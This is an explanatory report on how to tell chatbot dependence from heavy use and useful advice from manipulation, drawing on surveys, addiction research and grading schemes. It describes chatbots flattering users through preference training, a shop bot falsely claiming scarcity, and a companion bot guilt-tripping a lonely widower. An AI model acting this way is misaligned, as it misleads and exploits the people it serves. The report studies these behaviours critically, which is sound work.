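# Telling Convenience from Dependence, and Usefulness from Manipulation, in Everyday Use of Conversational AI

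## What are the two distinctions, and why are they hard to draw with a chatbot?

A chatbot, or conversational AI, is software that answers people in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on a large language model, a program that developers have trained on an enormous body of text and that produces a reply piece by piece. Most companies sell their chatbots as general assistants for writing, search, programming and advice. Others sell companion chatbots, such as Replika, mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in May 2026 that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

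People use chatbots because they are convenient, but that convenience raises worries about dependence and manipulation. Dependence means that a person cannot readily do without the chatbot, or functions worse or is distressed when it is unavailable. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of informing it. A person can experience either one without the other, but they are easy to confuse because both suggest that the person has lost some control to a machine.

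### How a chatbot gets its manner

In the first stage of training, developers fit a model to predict the next piece of text. The result has no settled manner, and can continue a love letter or an insult equally well. The manner comes mostly from post-training, the adjustments that developers make afterwards, and a large part of post-training is preference training. Raters (people, or a model standing in for them) look at two replies to the same message and mark the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to thousands of such choices, so that it gives every reply a score r. In the usual set-up the scores have to satisfy

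P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

so that a bigger gap in score means a more lopsided vote. Finally the developers adjust the chatbot toward high-scoring replies, while a penalty, whose strength engineers write as β, holds it near its starting point. If that adjustment ran all the way to its optimum, the chatbot would produce each reply in proportion to its original frequency multiplied by e^(r/β).

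In an invented example, a man asks a chatbot about his business plan. Of two well-written replies, one calls the plan promising and the other points out a flaw. Suppose raters pick the encouraging reply 55 times in 100. The gap in score is then ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If the model initially gave the two replies equally often and β is 0.1, training makes the encouraging reply e^2, or about 7.4, times as likely as the critical one, so the chatbot gives it 88% of the time. Real training is messier, but a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot.

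That habit is called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or sound advice warrant. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who use chatbots for social, emotional or entertainment purposes, and 35% said their bot at times agrees with them too much.

Warmth has a similar origin, since raters tend to like friendly replies, though developers also write a friendly tone directly into their instructions and training examples. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each contributes. Chatbots are patient because software does not tire, even when someone asks a tenth version of the same question. Some evidence suggests that chatbots are becoming warmer. Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, analyzed 100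 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and found a significant upward trend in relationship-seeking behavior, meaning the use of warmth, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest to build a bond. The trend alone does not show whether preference training, deliberate product design or something else caused it.

Much of what raters reward is good, such as clear answers, courtesy, and attention to what the person asked. But a rating only records the impression of someone who read the reply once, often while judging advice on somebody else's problem, so it can't show whether the advice turned out well six months later.

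### How many people take personal matters to a chatbot

Estimates of emotional use (turning to a chatbot to manage feelings, work through personal difficulties or have company) range from 4% of adults to about a third, mostly because the questions were worded differently.

The Pew Research Center asked narrow questions about chatbot use in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults. About half used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 42% had used one to search for information, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. The share who had used one for emotional support or advice was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over, according to *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they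 get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center put the figure at 27% of adult internet users, but it counted anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves, which two-thirds of the group had done. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) includes the full tables, which allow a fairer comparison with Pew's poll. Within the 27%, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters and 20% had turned to AI when lonely. Those are about 10% and 5% of adult internet users, very close to Pew's 10% and 4%.

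British figures look higher, but the questions were again broader. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional help at least once in the previous twelve months, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the same numbers from the same survey, so it is not a second confirmation. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, cite an Ipsos study for the BBC in which 58% of the public had used a large language model. Their own survey, from December 2025, found that 31% of regular users had used one for personal and emotional support. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) explains that this category includes asking for help with decisions,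 which is a good deal milder than confiding in a chatbot.

Some groups are well above the average. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought help from it with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. RAND research covered by The Washington Times (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for mental health advice, up from 13.1% a year earlier. *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people"; Kim, 2026) describes a South Korean recruitment firm's survey of 1,110 Generation Z job seekers, a group that is not representative of the country. Seventy percent had confided in generative AI, and 76% of those had acted on its advice.

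Developers' own statistics can seem to contradict the surveys when they count conversations rather than people. Anthropic, which makes Claude, estimated that 2.9% of conversations with it are "affective", a figure that *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) quotes alongside several of the surveys. Someone who has a hundred conversations a month, three of them about a failing marriage, adds almost nothing to that figure but counts as much in a survey as someone who talks about nothing else.

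Most confiding in chatbots happens on general assistants. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and 5% used AI designed for companionship. When Rainie and Husser asked their 1,000 respondents which chatbot they used most, for any purpose, 54% named ChatGPT, 27% Gemini and 1% Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. A rule or warning that applied only to companion products would therefore miss most people who confide in a chatbot.

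### Two separate questions

Reliance means using a chatbot's output or help for a task, and it can be well or badly judged. Relying on a chatbot for French verbs, for example, may be sensible. Dependence concerns how a person copes without the chatbot, and psychologists have several competing criteria for how much difficulty or distress counts as dependence. Attachment is an emotional bond with a chatbot. It can exist without dependence, as when someone is fond of a chatbot but has no trouble going on holiday without it.

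Whether an influence is manipulative depends on how it works. Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does, and rational persuasion does this by openly giving reasons the person can assess. Manipulation uses other methods, such as inventing a deadline or playing on guilt, although philosophers dispute exactly which methods count.

The two questions call for different evidence. To find out whether a man depends on his chatbot, one could take it away for two weeks and watch what happens, without reading anything it had written to him. That test would not show whether the chatbot had manipulated him, because that depends on what it wrote and whether it was true and relevant. The table gives an everyday example of each combination.

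| | The person can readily do without the chatbot | The person cannot readily do without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The chatbot informs the person's judgment** | *Neither.* A tenant asks for a polite draft of a letter to her landlord, corrects a date and sends it. | *Dependence alone.* A salesman has let a chatbot write every customer e-mail for a year. It did so accurately, as he asked. During an outage he cannot get a reply started. |
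| **The chatbot gets around or exploits it** | *Manipulation alone.* A first-time visitor to an online shop asks its chatbot about a coat. It replies, falsely, that only one is left. She buys the coat and never uses the chatbot again. | *Both.* A widower cannot sleep without his nightly talk with a companion chatbot. When he types goodnight, it replies that it will be lonely without him, and he stays another hour. |

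Survey answers give some support to separating dependence from manipulation. Of the users whom Rainie and Anderson polled, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. Rainie and Anderson don't report how many users said both, but even if everyone who felt manipulated also felt dependent, 17% felt dependent and not manipulated. The share who felt manipulated but not dependent could be anywhere from zero to 22%. These figures also cover only what users felt, and people can be manipulated without knowing it. The woman with the coat, for example, would answer no if she never learned that the shop had forty more.

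Dependence and manipulation can occur separately, but they are related. The widower has more to lose by logging off than the shopper does, so a plea to stay affects him more, and each extra hour may make the next night without the chatbot harder.

### Why a chatbot blurs both lines

A chatbot is harder to judge than a calculator or an advertisement because it raises questions of both dependence and manipulation, often in the same conversation. A calculator raises only the question of dependence. Plenty of people cannot do long division without one, but nobody suspects it of steering them, because it gives everyone the same answer to the same problem, whatever they would like to hear. An advertisement is meant to steer people, so manipulation is a concern, but readers generally know who paid for it and why, it cannot respond to their objections, and hardly anyone depends on it.

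The distinctions are hard to draw partly because a chatbot tailors its answers to the individual. Good advice on leaving a job has to take account of the person's savings, temper and fear of a particular manager, and so does an effective attempt to exploit that person. Personal tailoring therefore doesn't distinguish manipulation from useful advice, although it might be a sign of manipulation in a leaflet that mentioned the reader's divorce. The conversation is also private. When thousands of people see the same poster, some of them complain, but nobody else reads the reply a chatbot wrote for one user.

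A chatbot is also always available, which is a real benefit, especially for people kept from professional help by cost, stigma or a shortage of services. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a survey of 4,641 people in seven countries, lists these barriers. But constant availability removes an ordinary test of dependence. When friends are asleep or a therapist is on holiday, people find out how well they manage without them. Somebody with a chatbot on their phone may go a year without such a gap. So respondents to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey were mostly guessing when they said how much they would miss talking to AI about personal matters if they no longer could. Of those respondents, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all.

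The distinctions are also hard to draw because a chatbot mixes roles. A woman might ask one to tidy the wording of a resignation letter, then ask whether she should resign, and then stay to talk about how frightened she is. Within ten minutes it has been a tool, an adviser and company, all in the same voice. Each role has its own standard. A tool should work, an adviser should tell her things she would rather not hear, and from company she may reasonably want comfort and little else. A warm, agreeable reply that is right for company can be bad advice, and nothing on the screen shows when the role has changed.

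*She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study that combined a survey of 202 people with 30 interviews with frequent users of ChatGPT and Replika, found people using ChatGPT as an emotional confidant and Replika as a writing assistant, despite how the products are branded. Users were drawn to humanlike qualities such as emotional resonance, but also to constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance, which are not humanlike. Rainie and Husser's respondents, who used chatbots less intensively, were more cautious. Of these, 45% called AI just a tool, 38% called it mostly a tool with which they sometimes had friendly conversations, and 17% called it somewhat like a friend or confidante. The middle group is hard to place if users are sorted into only two kinds.

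The distinctions are hard to draw even for users who know that a chatbot is a program. The heavy users in the interviews formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had real human qualities. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey wrote that AI does not care about its users but that "it is good at making me feel like it does". In the same survey, 20% had used AI to assess whether they were using AI in a healthy or a dependent way. If the chatbot tends to agree with users, those who hope to hear that their use is healthy will probably hear it.

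## When does relying on a chatbot become dependence?

Researchers have not settled on a criterion for when chatbot use becomes dependence. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of excessive or harmful AI use and found that researchers often used "reliance", "dependence" and "addiction" interchangeably. One of the studies, from 2025, describes AI dependency as a recognized form of behavioral addiction, while another from the same year uses "addiction" for severe damage to health and social life and "dependence" for milder trouble such as poor time management.

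Most proposals rest on one of four criteria. Engineers check whether a person's trust matches the system's reliability, while addiction researchers look for a set of symptoms. Other researchers look at how the person copes when the chatbot is unavailable. Philosophers of autonomy would ask whether the person approves of the habit after thinking it over.

### Does the person's trust match the system's reliability?

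Engineers faced this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation for something it can't do well, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have done the job. Reliance is appropriate when it matches the system's abilities.

Lee and See also argue that people respond to technology socially, and that trust guides them when a system is too complex to understand fully. Few people understand how a chatbot arrives at a particular reply, so most users have to rely on trust. A friendly manner can raise that trust without making the answers more accurate.

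A person's trust in a chatbot can match its average accuracy and still be too low for some subjects and too high for others. Suppose a chatbot is right 98% of the time about French verbs and 60% of the time about local tax rules. A woman who asks about both equally often, and expects it to be right 80% of the time, is very close to the true average of 79%. But she wastes time double-checking verbs and files an incorrect tax return. Lee and See call the overall match calibration. Her trust is well calibrated, but it has poor "resolution", their term for how finely a person's trust follows differences in what the system can do.

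This criterion works well for factual questions and office work, where somebody can eventually check the answer. It is much harder to apply to comfort, because comforting words can't be scored for accuracy. The criterion also doesn't detect dependence. A salesman who can no longer start an e-mail without a chatbot may trust it only as much as its accuracy warrants. A tourist who believes a chatbot's wrong answer about a museum's opening hours has trusted it too much, but nobody would call him dependent.

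### Does the person have the symptoms of an addiction?

Addiction researchers look first at the person's behavior, not the chatbot's accuracy. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association grouped gambling disorder with alcohol and drug disorders in its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5. The World Health Organization later included gambling and gaming disorder in its classification, the ICD-11, as *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* recounts. Neither manual includes a disorder of chatbot use. Researchers who suspect such a disorder usually borrow the symptoms of the recognized ones, but most of those symptoms can have an innocent explanation.

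| Symptom | What it might look like with a chatbot | A more innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preoccupation | Planning the next conversation all through dinner | The person is absorbed in a project, as people are in a good novel |
| Withdrawal | Feeling restless or anxious when the service is down | The outage fell on the day of a deadline |
| Tolerance | Needing longer sessions to get the same comfort | The person has found more uses for it |
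| Loss of control | Deciding night after night to stop at eleven, and still typing at one | Hard to find one if it keeps happening |
| Impairment | Losing sleep, or falling behind at work | Depression is causing both the poor work and the chatting |
| Displacement | Giving up friends or hobbies | The friends had already moved away |
| Mood relief | Opening the app after every quarrel | Other people go for a walk or ring a sister |

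Loss of control and impairment are stronger signs of dependence than preoccupation and tolerance, which fit an enthusiast about as well as someone in trouble. For social media, the study just named concluded that neither preoccupation nor tolerance indicates problematic use. Hours of use aren't in the table. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier researchers that neither the frequency nor the amount of a behavior is enough to make it an addiction.

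Researchers also disagree about how many symptoms a person must have to count as addicted. The psychologist Mark Griffiths's influential version of the list has six components: salience (his word for preoccupation), mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. In *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities* (2017), he insists that a person must show all six, and that very few people do. Many questionnaires based on his model require fewer, so he thinks most published studies overstate how common behavioral addictions are.

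### Is "addiction" the right word?

Some psychologists think that the borrowing was a mistake from the start. Kardefelt-Winther (2017), in *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?*, proposed a stricter definition with several co-authors. Their follow-up note, *Behavioural addiction open definition 2.0* (2017), describes its focus as "significant and persistent functional impairment", which means that the person's life has to suffer badly and for a long time. They also listed four situations in which nobody should speak of addiction:

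- an underlying disorder, such as depression, explains the behavior better;
- the harm follows from a willful choice, as in high-level sport;
- the person is intensely involved for a long period, at the expense of other things, but without significant impairment or distress;
- the behavior is a way of coping.

These exclusions would rule out many cases of chatbot use. The last one would exclude a lonely man who talks to a companion chatbot every night, however badly his life was going, because he is using it to cope. Griffiths objects that the same rule would exclude most alcoholics, since many people drink to cope and nearly all of them chose their first drink. He has a point, because why someone started a habit doesn't settle whether they can stop. But he contests only three of the four exclusions, not the one for intense involvement without impairment. The two sides therefore agree about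 heavy, harmless use, which probably covers most people who worry about how often they open ChatGPT.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, applied the argument to chatbots. (Billieux also worked on the 2017 definition, so the two sources are not fully independent.) They counted at least four questionnaires for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that researchers need convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment before anyone uses the word "addiction", and they judged that existing studies provided none. They fear that a premature label will lead to needless treatment and to excessive regulation of a useful tool.

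Later reviews have not overturned that judgment. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a critical narrative review of 12 studies in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers accepted that people form personally meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but found that the studies did not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. They described involvement as a wide spectrum. There is also little direct evidence on dependence that people cannot control. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) covers 51 publications, of which 22 offered direct evidence about causes, effects or associations. Only five of those 22 dealt with uncontrolled dependence, and none of the 22 supported a firm causal model.

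Karen Shen and her colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) studied Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared that they were. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that some couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious or upset when they tried to quit, or saw their work, studies or relationships suffer. In CP24's *its just been my best friend* (2026), Shen added that some had gone back after trying to stop, and that one had felt chest pain when away from the chatbot. Her senior colleague Dongwook Yoon complained that "some researchers deny it's even a real issue". *Accros à ChatGPT ou Claude, ils rejoignent des groupes de parole* ("Hooked on ChatGPT or Claude, they join support groups"; Golberg, 2026) describes Zoom meetings modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous, for people who want to get sober and have no real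 help from any health system.

These accounts describe impaired control, distress and damage to daily life, which is part of the evidence that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues asked for. But they come from people who had already decided that they had a problem, so they can't show how common it is. No clinician examined these people to find out whether depression or anxiety came first. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reports failed attempts to cut down among students but doesn't treat the condition as an established diagnosis.

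It seems reasonable to believe what the people in the Zoom meetings say is happening to them and still doubt that psychiatry needs a new diagnosis. The term "problematic use", meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with other parts of life, describes their trouble without implying a cause. The drawback of avoiding a stronger term is that people without a diagnosis may find it harder to get treatment.

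### What happens when the chatbot is unavailable?

A person can depend on a chatbot without feeling compelled to use it. The salesman who has forgotten how to start an e-mail feels no craving for the chatbot and would happily go a week without it. To identify cases like his, one has to look at how people function without the tool.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, gives the most detailed version of this criterion. To grade a very large number of conversations with Claude, the researchers wrote instructions for a language model to follow. One set of instructions grades "reliance and dependency" on four levels. The examples in the table are shortened from the researchers' own illustrations.

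| Level | How the person manages without the chatbot | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Normally; the chatbot is one resource among many | An employee prepares talking points for an annual review |
| Mild | With some unease or loss of confidence, but daily life goes on | Someone sends one e-mail without having the chatbot look it over, and worries all day |
| Moderate | With difficulty and distress; most problems go to the chatbot first | Someone comes back three times in a day about a conflict with a boss, after journaling and talking to a partner did not help |
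| Severe | Hardly at all; other support has collapsed, or the person refuses it | Someone asks whether to get out of bed, what to wear and whether to eat breakfast |

Sharma and colleagues also give the grader a list of things that are not evidence of dependency, which includes long conversations, multiple sessions, sharing vulnerable material, asking questions across many areas of life, finding the chatbot very helpful, and preferring it for certain tasks. They warn against reading anything into politeness or enthusiasm, so a user who thanks the chatbot warmly should not score higher for it. The grader has to keep returning to the question "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" If the person can function normally without it, the grader should rate their dependency as "none", even if they use the chatbot heavily.

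The exclusions are the most useful part of the scheme because they cover most of what alarms onlookers. For example, a woman might spend two hours a day with a chatbot, tell it about her divorce, and ask it about many subjects, from mortgages to cooking. This shows that she uses it heavily, which isn't enough to establish dependence.

The grading is less reliable. Conversations take place while the chatbot is available, so the grader rarely sees how a user copes without it and has to rely on what the user writes about that. "I'm addicted" counts as a sign of the severe level, though people also say this casually about hobbies such as crosswords. Some of the examples also seem to conflict with the rule. Sharma and colleagues place at the moderate level a user with chronic anxiety who texts a partner or does breathing exercises when the chatbot is unavailable. These alternatives take longer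 and are harder, but the user manages, which sounds more like the mild level under the rule.

A bigger difficulty is that people function badly without many things that only help them. A short-sighted driver cannot work without glasses. A man with dyslexia who uses a chatbot to write to his landlord may be stuck during an outage, but the chatbot has given him an ability he never had. Judging such cases requires knowing what, if anything, the person has lost by coming to need the tool.

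Sharma and colleagues take up that question with the example of a person who loses the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining access to GPS. They do not consider this person any less in charge of their life. On their account, losing a skill takes away a person's power only when the person needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them, or to act on their values. A sailor who relies on GPS for her position still chooses her own port. But a father who can no longer tell whether he was unfair to his daughter without describing the quarrel to a chatbot has lost something he needs for making up his own mind, and this loss matters even if the chatbot is always available.

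Relying on navigation instruments is not always harmless. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket after the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The ship had been drifting off course for a day or more, but the officers trusted the display and did not notice. They didn't need to know how to navigate by the stars, but they did need an independent way to find out that the display was wrong. So the skills a person can safely give up seem to be those that someone or something else can check. For a chatbot user, these might include conjugating French verbs and planning meals, but not recognizing a bad answer.

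### Would the person approve on reflection?

People also function badly without their husbands or wives, but few want treatment for it. A philosopher of autonomy would look at whether the person approves of the need after learning and considering how it works. This approval is usually called reflective endorsement, and it can apply to a person's own habit or to an influence on them.

Harry Frankfurt set out the basic idea, that people have desires about their own desires, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He imagined one addict who takes a drug against his own will, wishing he didn't crave it, and a willing addict who craves it just as strongly and is glad he does. By this standard, a student who keeps reopening a companion app while wishing she could leave it alone has a problem that a contented user who opens it just as often does not. The willing addict is not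 at odds with himself, but he is still an addict and may be unable to stop.

Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. A person can use that capacity to accept strict limits, so for Dworkin, choosing the discipline of a monastery or an army does not by itself make someone less autonomous. Sharma and colleagues similarly don't regard deferring to a chatbot as harmful in itself, and they note that adults sometimes enter relationships in which they hand over authority.

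One objection is that dependence can shape the user's endorsement of the habit. At the severe level of the reliance scale, one sign is that users no longer trust their own judgment, and such users may well ask the chatbot whether relying on it is good for them. Even a man who still trusts his own judgment may, after a year without seeing friends, sincerely prefer his chatbot to company because he has forgotten what company was like.

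Philosophers have tried to repair the criterion by adding conditions. Dworkin required that the approval itself come about independently, not through manipulation or deception. John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), looked at how the desire developed. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it, provided that they are thinking clearly and not deceiving themselves. A chatbot user could apply this test by learning that raters' preferences helped train the chatbot to be agreeable, then looking back at how the nightly conversations became a habit. The user has endorsed the habit if they don't mind what they learn, but not if they feel deceived.

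The repair is only partial, because dependence may have impaired the ability to think clearly, and any check on a person's reflection relies on further judgment that the habit may also have influenced. But this objection needs a limit. Marriages, religions and schools also shape the standards by which people later approve of them, and it would be absurd to conclude that no happily married person's approval counts. Doubting someone's approval requires a particular reason, such as that it lasts only while the person stays away from friends, or that it disappears after a two-week break. Regret is another reason. Sharma and colleagues treat remarks like "I can't believe I listened to what you said" as a sign that the user acted against their own values, though they note that the absence of such remarks proves nothing.

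### One heavy user under all four criteria

Ruth, an invented example, is a school secretary who uses a general-purpose chatbot for about three hours a day. At work it drafts her letters to parents, and she checks every name and date. In the evening she tells it about the day's row with her fifteen-year-old son and asks who was in the wrong. It usually sides with her, and she usually believes it. She once gave up the evening talks for Lent and lasted nine days. When the service went down for two days, she wrote the letters herself, slowly. On the second evening she rang her sister, and halfway through the call she decided that she herself had started the row. She slept badly but went to work as normal. Her job is going well and she still sings in a choir. She likes the evening talks because they keep her from shouting.

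By Lee and See's criterion, her trust in the letters is appropriate because she knows where the chatbot might make mistakes and checks those places. Her trust in its verdicts on her son is misuse, because even a very capable model would be judging from only one side of the quarrel.

The addiction list gives a weaker, more confusing result. Ruth uses the chatbot for mood relief, has failed once to stop, and had a bad night without it. A questionnaire with a low threshold might flag her. Griffiths would not, because she doesn't show all six of his components, and neither would Kardefelt-Winther, because nothing in her life has suffered.

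Her three hours a day don't affect her rating on the reliance scale. She got through the outage with some discomfort, so her reliance is rated none for letters and mild for the evenings. A strict grader might choose moderate for the evenings because she closely resembles the anxious user who texts a partner instead. The phone call matters more than the bad night because she could still work out for herself who had started the row, a skill that the father in the earlier example has lost and she hasn't yet.

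Ruth's view of the habit depends on which part she is considering. She approves of having somewhere to calm down, and probably still would after learning that chatbots tend to agree with their users, because the calm doesn't depend on the chatbot being right. She would be less likely to approve of relying on the chatbot to judge her son, especially if asked the morning after she rang her sister.

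So Ruth is at most mildly dependent, and not addicted on any strict definition, but she is still getting bad advice about her son. Limiting her hours would do little to fix that, since the chatbot can agree with her in five minutes. She would do better to tell it her son's side of the argument too, or to ring her sister more often.

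## Can questionnaires and usage data tell dependence from heavy use?

Judging whether Ruth depended on her chatbot took details such as the phone call to her sister. Researchers who study hundreds of users rarely have such details, so they work with questionnaires, users' own accounts and saved conversations. These can show that more is going on than heavy use, but they can't yet reliably identify who is dependent.

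### How a questionnaire turns symptoms into a score

Sen-Chi Yu and two colleagues published the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale in 2024. They adapted the disputed list of addiction symptoms into 11 statements, which fall roughly into four groups:

- Habit: ChatGPT keeps coming to mind; I open it without having meant to; I spend more and more time on it.
- Harm: I lose sleep over it; I put off necessary tasks; I have lost interest in things I used to enjoy; I carry on despite the problems it causes.
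- Control and withdrawal: I get anxious or irritable when I can't use it; I have tried to cut down and failed.
- Secrecy and relief: I hide how much I use it; I turn to it when I feel helpless or anxious.

Respondents rate each of the 11 statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 4 (strong agreement), so totals range from 11 to 44. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports an average of 15.9 and a median of 13 for Yu's original sample. With a median that low, at least half of the respondents must have strongly disagreed with nine or more statements.

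People can get the same total score from very different answers. Suppose Ruth gives a 4 for turning to the chatbot when anxious, a 3 for failing to cut down, a 3 for being irritable without it, and a 1 for everything else, for a total of 18. A student who gives a 4 for losing sleep, a 3 for putting off his coursework, a 3 for losing interest in football, and a 1 for everything else also scores 18, though only his life is suffering.

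Researchers usually check first whether the statements hang together. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha. When the statements vary about equally, it is

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them. Suh and colleagues used a ten-statement version and got an alpha of 0.87, which implies an average correlation of about 0.4. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. But ten statements about loving chess would also hang together, so a high alpha doesn't show that the scale measures dependence.

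To check this, researchers compare the scores with other measures. Yu's team found that higher scores were associated with depression and psychological distress, which suggests that the scale measures more than frequent use. Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026), in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, compared it with the AI Dependence Scale and found that people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other. This is weaker evidence, because both questionnaires include statements about feeling distressed without access and failing to cut down. A stronger test would compare people's scores with how they cope when they lose access.

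### Young adults who call themselves dependent

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, gave statements from several of these scales to 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. They also asked participants directly whether they felt dependent, and 74 agreed. These 74 should have scored high if the scales captured what they meant, but their overall scores on every dependence scale fell on the "disagree" side. The table gives the median answers to some of the questions.

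| Question | The 74 who felt dependent | The other 216 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often do you use chatbots? | Several times a day | Several times a week |
| How long is one session? (1 to 7) | 2 | 2 |
| I always need chatbots to be available (1 to 5) | 2.5 | 1 |
| I become fully absorbed (1 to 4) | 3 | 1 |
| I rely on them too much (1 to 4) | 2 | 1 |
| I feel uneasy or upset when I can't use them (1 to 4) | 2 | 1 |
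| I find my use hard to control (1 to 4) | 1 | 1 |
| I have tried to cut down and failed (1 to 4) | 1 | 1 |
| I lose sleep over them (1 to 4) | 1 | 1 |

Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match what young adults experience as dependence. In their written answers, participants described going to the chatbot first with almost any question, using it to save time, and having it do schoolwork, make decisions and sort out their feelings. One felt unable to decide anything before consulting it. Several doubted they could still manage alone. Only five of the 74 gave companionship as a reason for using chatbots, and few described anything like a craving.

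Another explanation is that some participants used the word "dependent" loosely. Half of those who described themselves as dependent disagreed that they needed chatbots to be available (the median was 2.5). Some may have meant only that they used chatbots constantly and felt they shouldn't.

Each explanation is probably right for some of the 74. The scales barely measure what a person can still do unaided, so the salesman who can't start an e-mail during an outage could score close to the minimum. But someone who says "I'm dependent on it" and also denies needing it to be available is more likely describing a habit.

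Participants who used chatbots more often felt more dependent on them, with a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.17 for session length. This doesn't establish frequency as a good test of dependence, because people may judge their dependence by how often they open the app. If so, the correlation reflects how they see themselves rather than how they would cope without chatbots.

### What came before the trouble

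Suh and colleagues looked for warning signs by following up with people who had taken part in a 2024 experiment on social and emotional chatbot use. At the end of the experiment, participants had rated four motives for using AI: escaping problems, having company, being entertained and getting things done. A year later, 114 of the original 149 answered a survey that included ten statements about problematic use, nine of them from Yu's scale.

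People with stronger motives in 2024 reported more problematic use in 2025. A person whose overall motivation was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.37 points higher on the five-point scale. The association held for every motive, even getting things done, but the sample was too small to show whether any motive mattered more than another.

Suh and colleagues then asked what connected the early motives to the later problems. They used mediation analysis, which multiplies two associations: how strongly the motive goes with some intermediate factor, and how strongly that factor goes with problematic use among people with the same motive. For overall motivation, in units of standard deviations, the results were

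through emotional use: 0.58 × 0.55 ≈ 0.32

through frequency of use: 0.33 × 0.29 ≈ 0.10

Emotional use could account for roughly 60% of the total association of about 0.54, and frequency for 18%. When the researchers put both factors into one model with two other purposes, emotional use still accounted for much more than frequency, at 0.28 against 0.05. Even among people who had come to AI to get things done, emotional use accounted for most of the association.

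The measure of emotional use was crude, with only two statements, one about using AI to manage feelings and one about using it to overcome difficulties. A programmer stuck on a bug might agree with the second. The measure also overlapped with the problem scale, which included a statement about turning to AI when helpless or anxious. The link remained when Suh and colleagues used either emotional statement alone, and when they dropped the overlapping statement from the problem scale.

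A more serious weakness is that participants reported their emotional use, frequency of use and problems in the same 2025 survey. Emotional use may have led to the problems, but people whose use was already problematic might also have started talking to the chatbot about their feelings, or something else, such as a divorce that year, could have caused both. Nobody measured problematic use in 2024, so it may already have been present then. The loneliness results depended on when loneliness was measured. Participants who were lonely in 2025 reported more problematic use that year, but loneliness in 2024 barely predicted problematic use in 2025.

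Hardly anyone in the study had serious problems. The average score was 1.62 out of 5, and only seven of the 114 participants scored above the midpoint. The 35 people who didn't return had been more impulsive than those who did and more likely to have a mental-health condition (74% against 47%), so the follow-up probably lost some of those most at risk. Suh and colleagues also left out the two of Yu's statements closest to dependence, on distress without access and failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey covered them. The result is therefore better evidence about mild differences among ordinary users than about who becomes dependent.

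### People who say they are addicted

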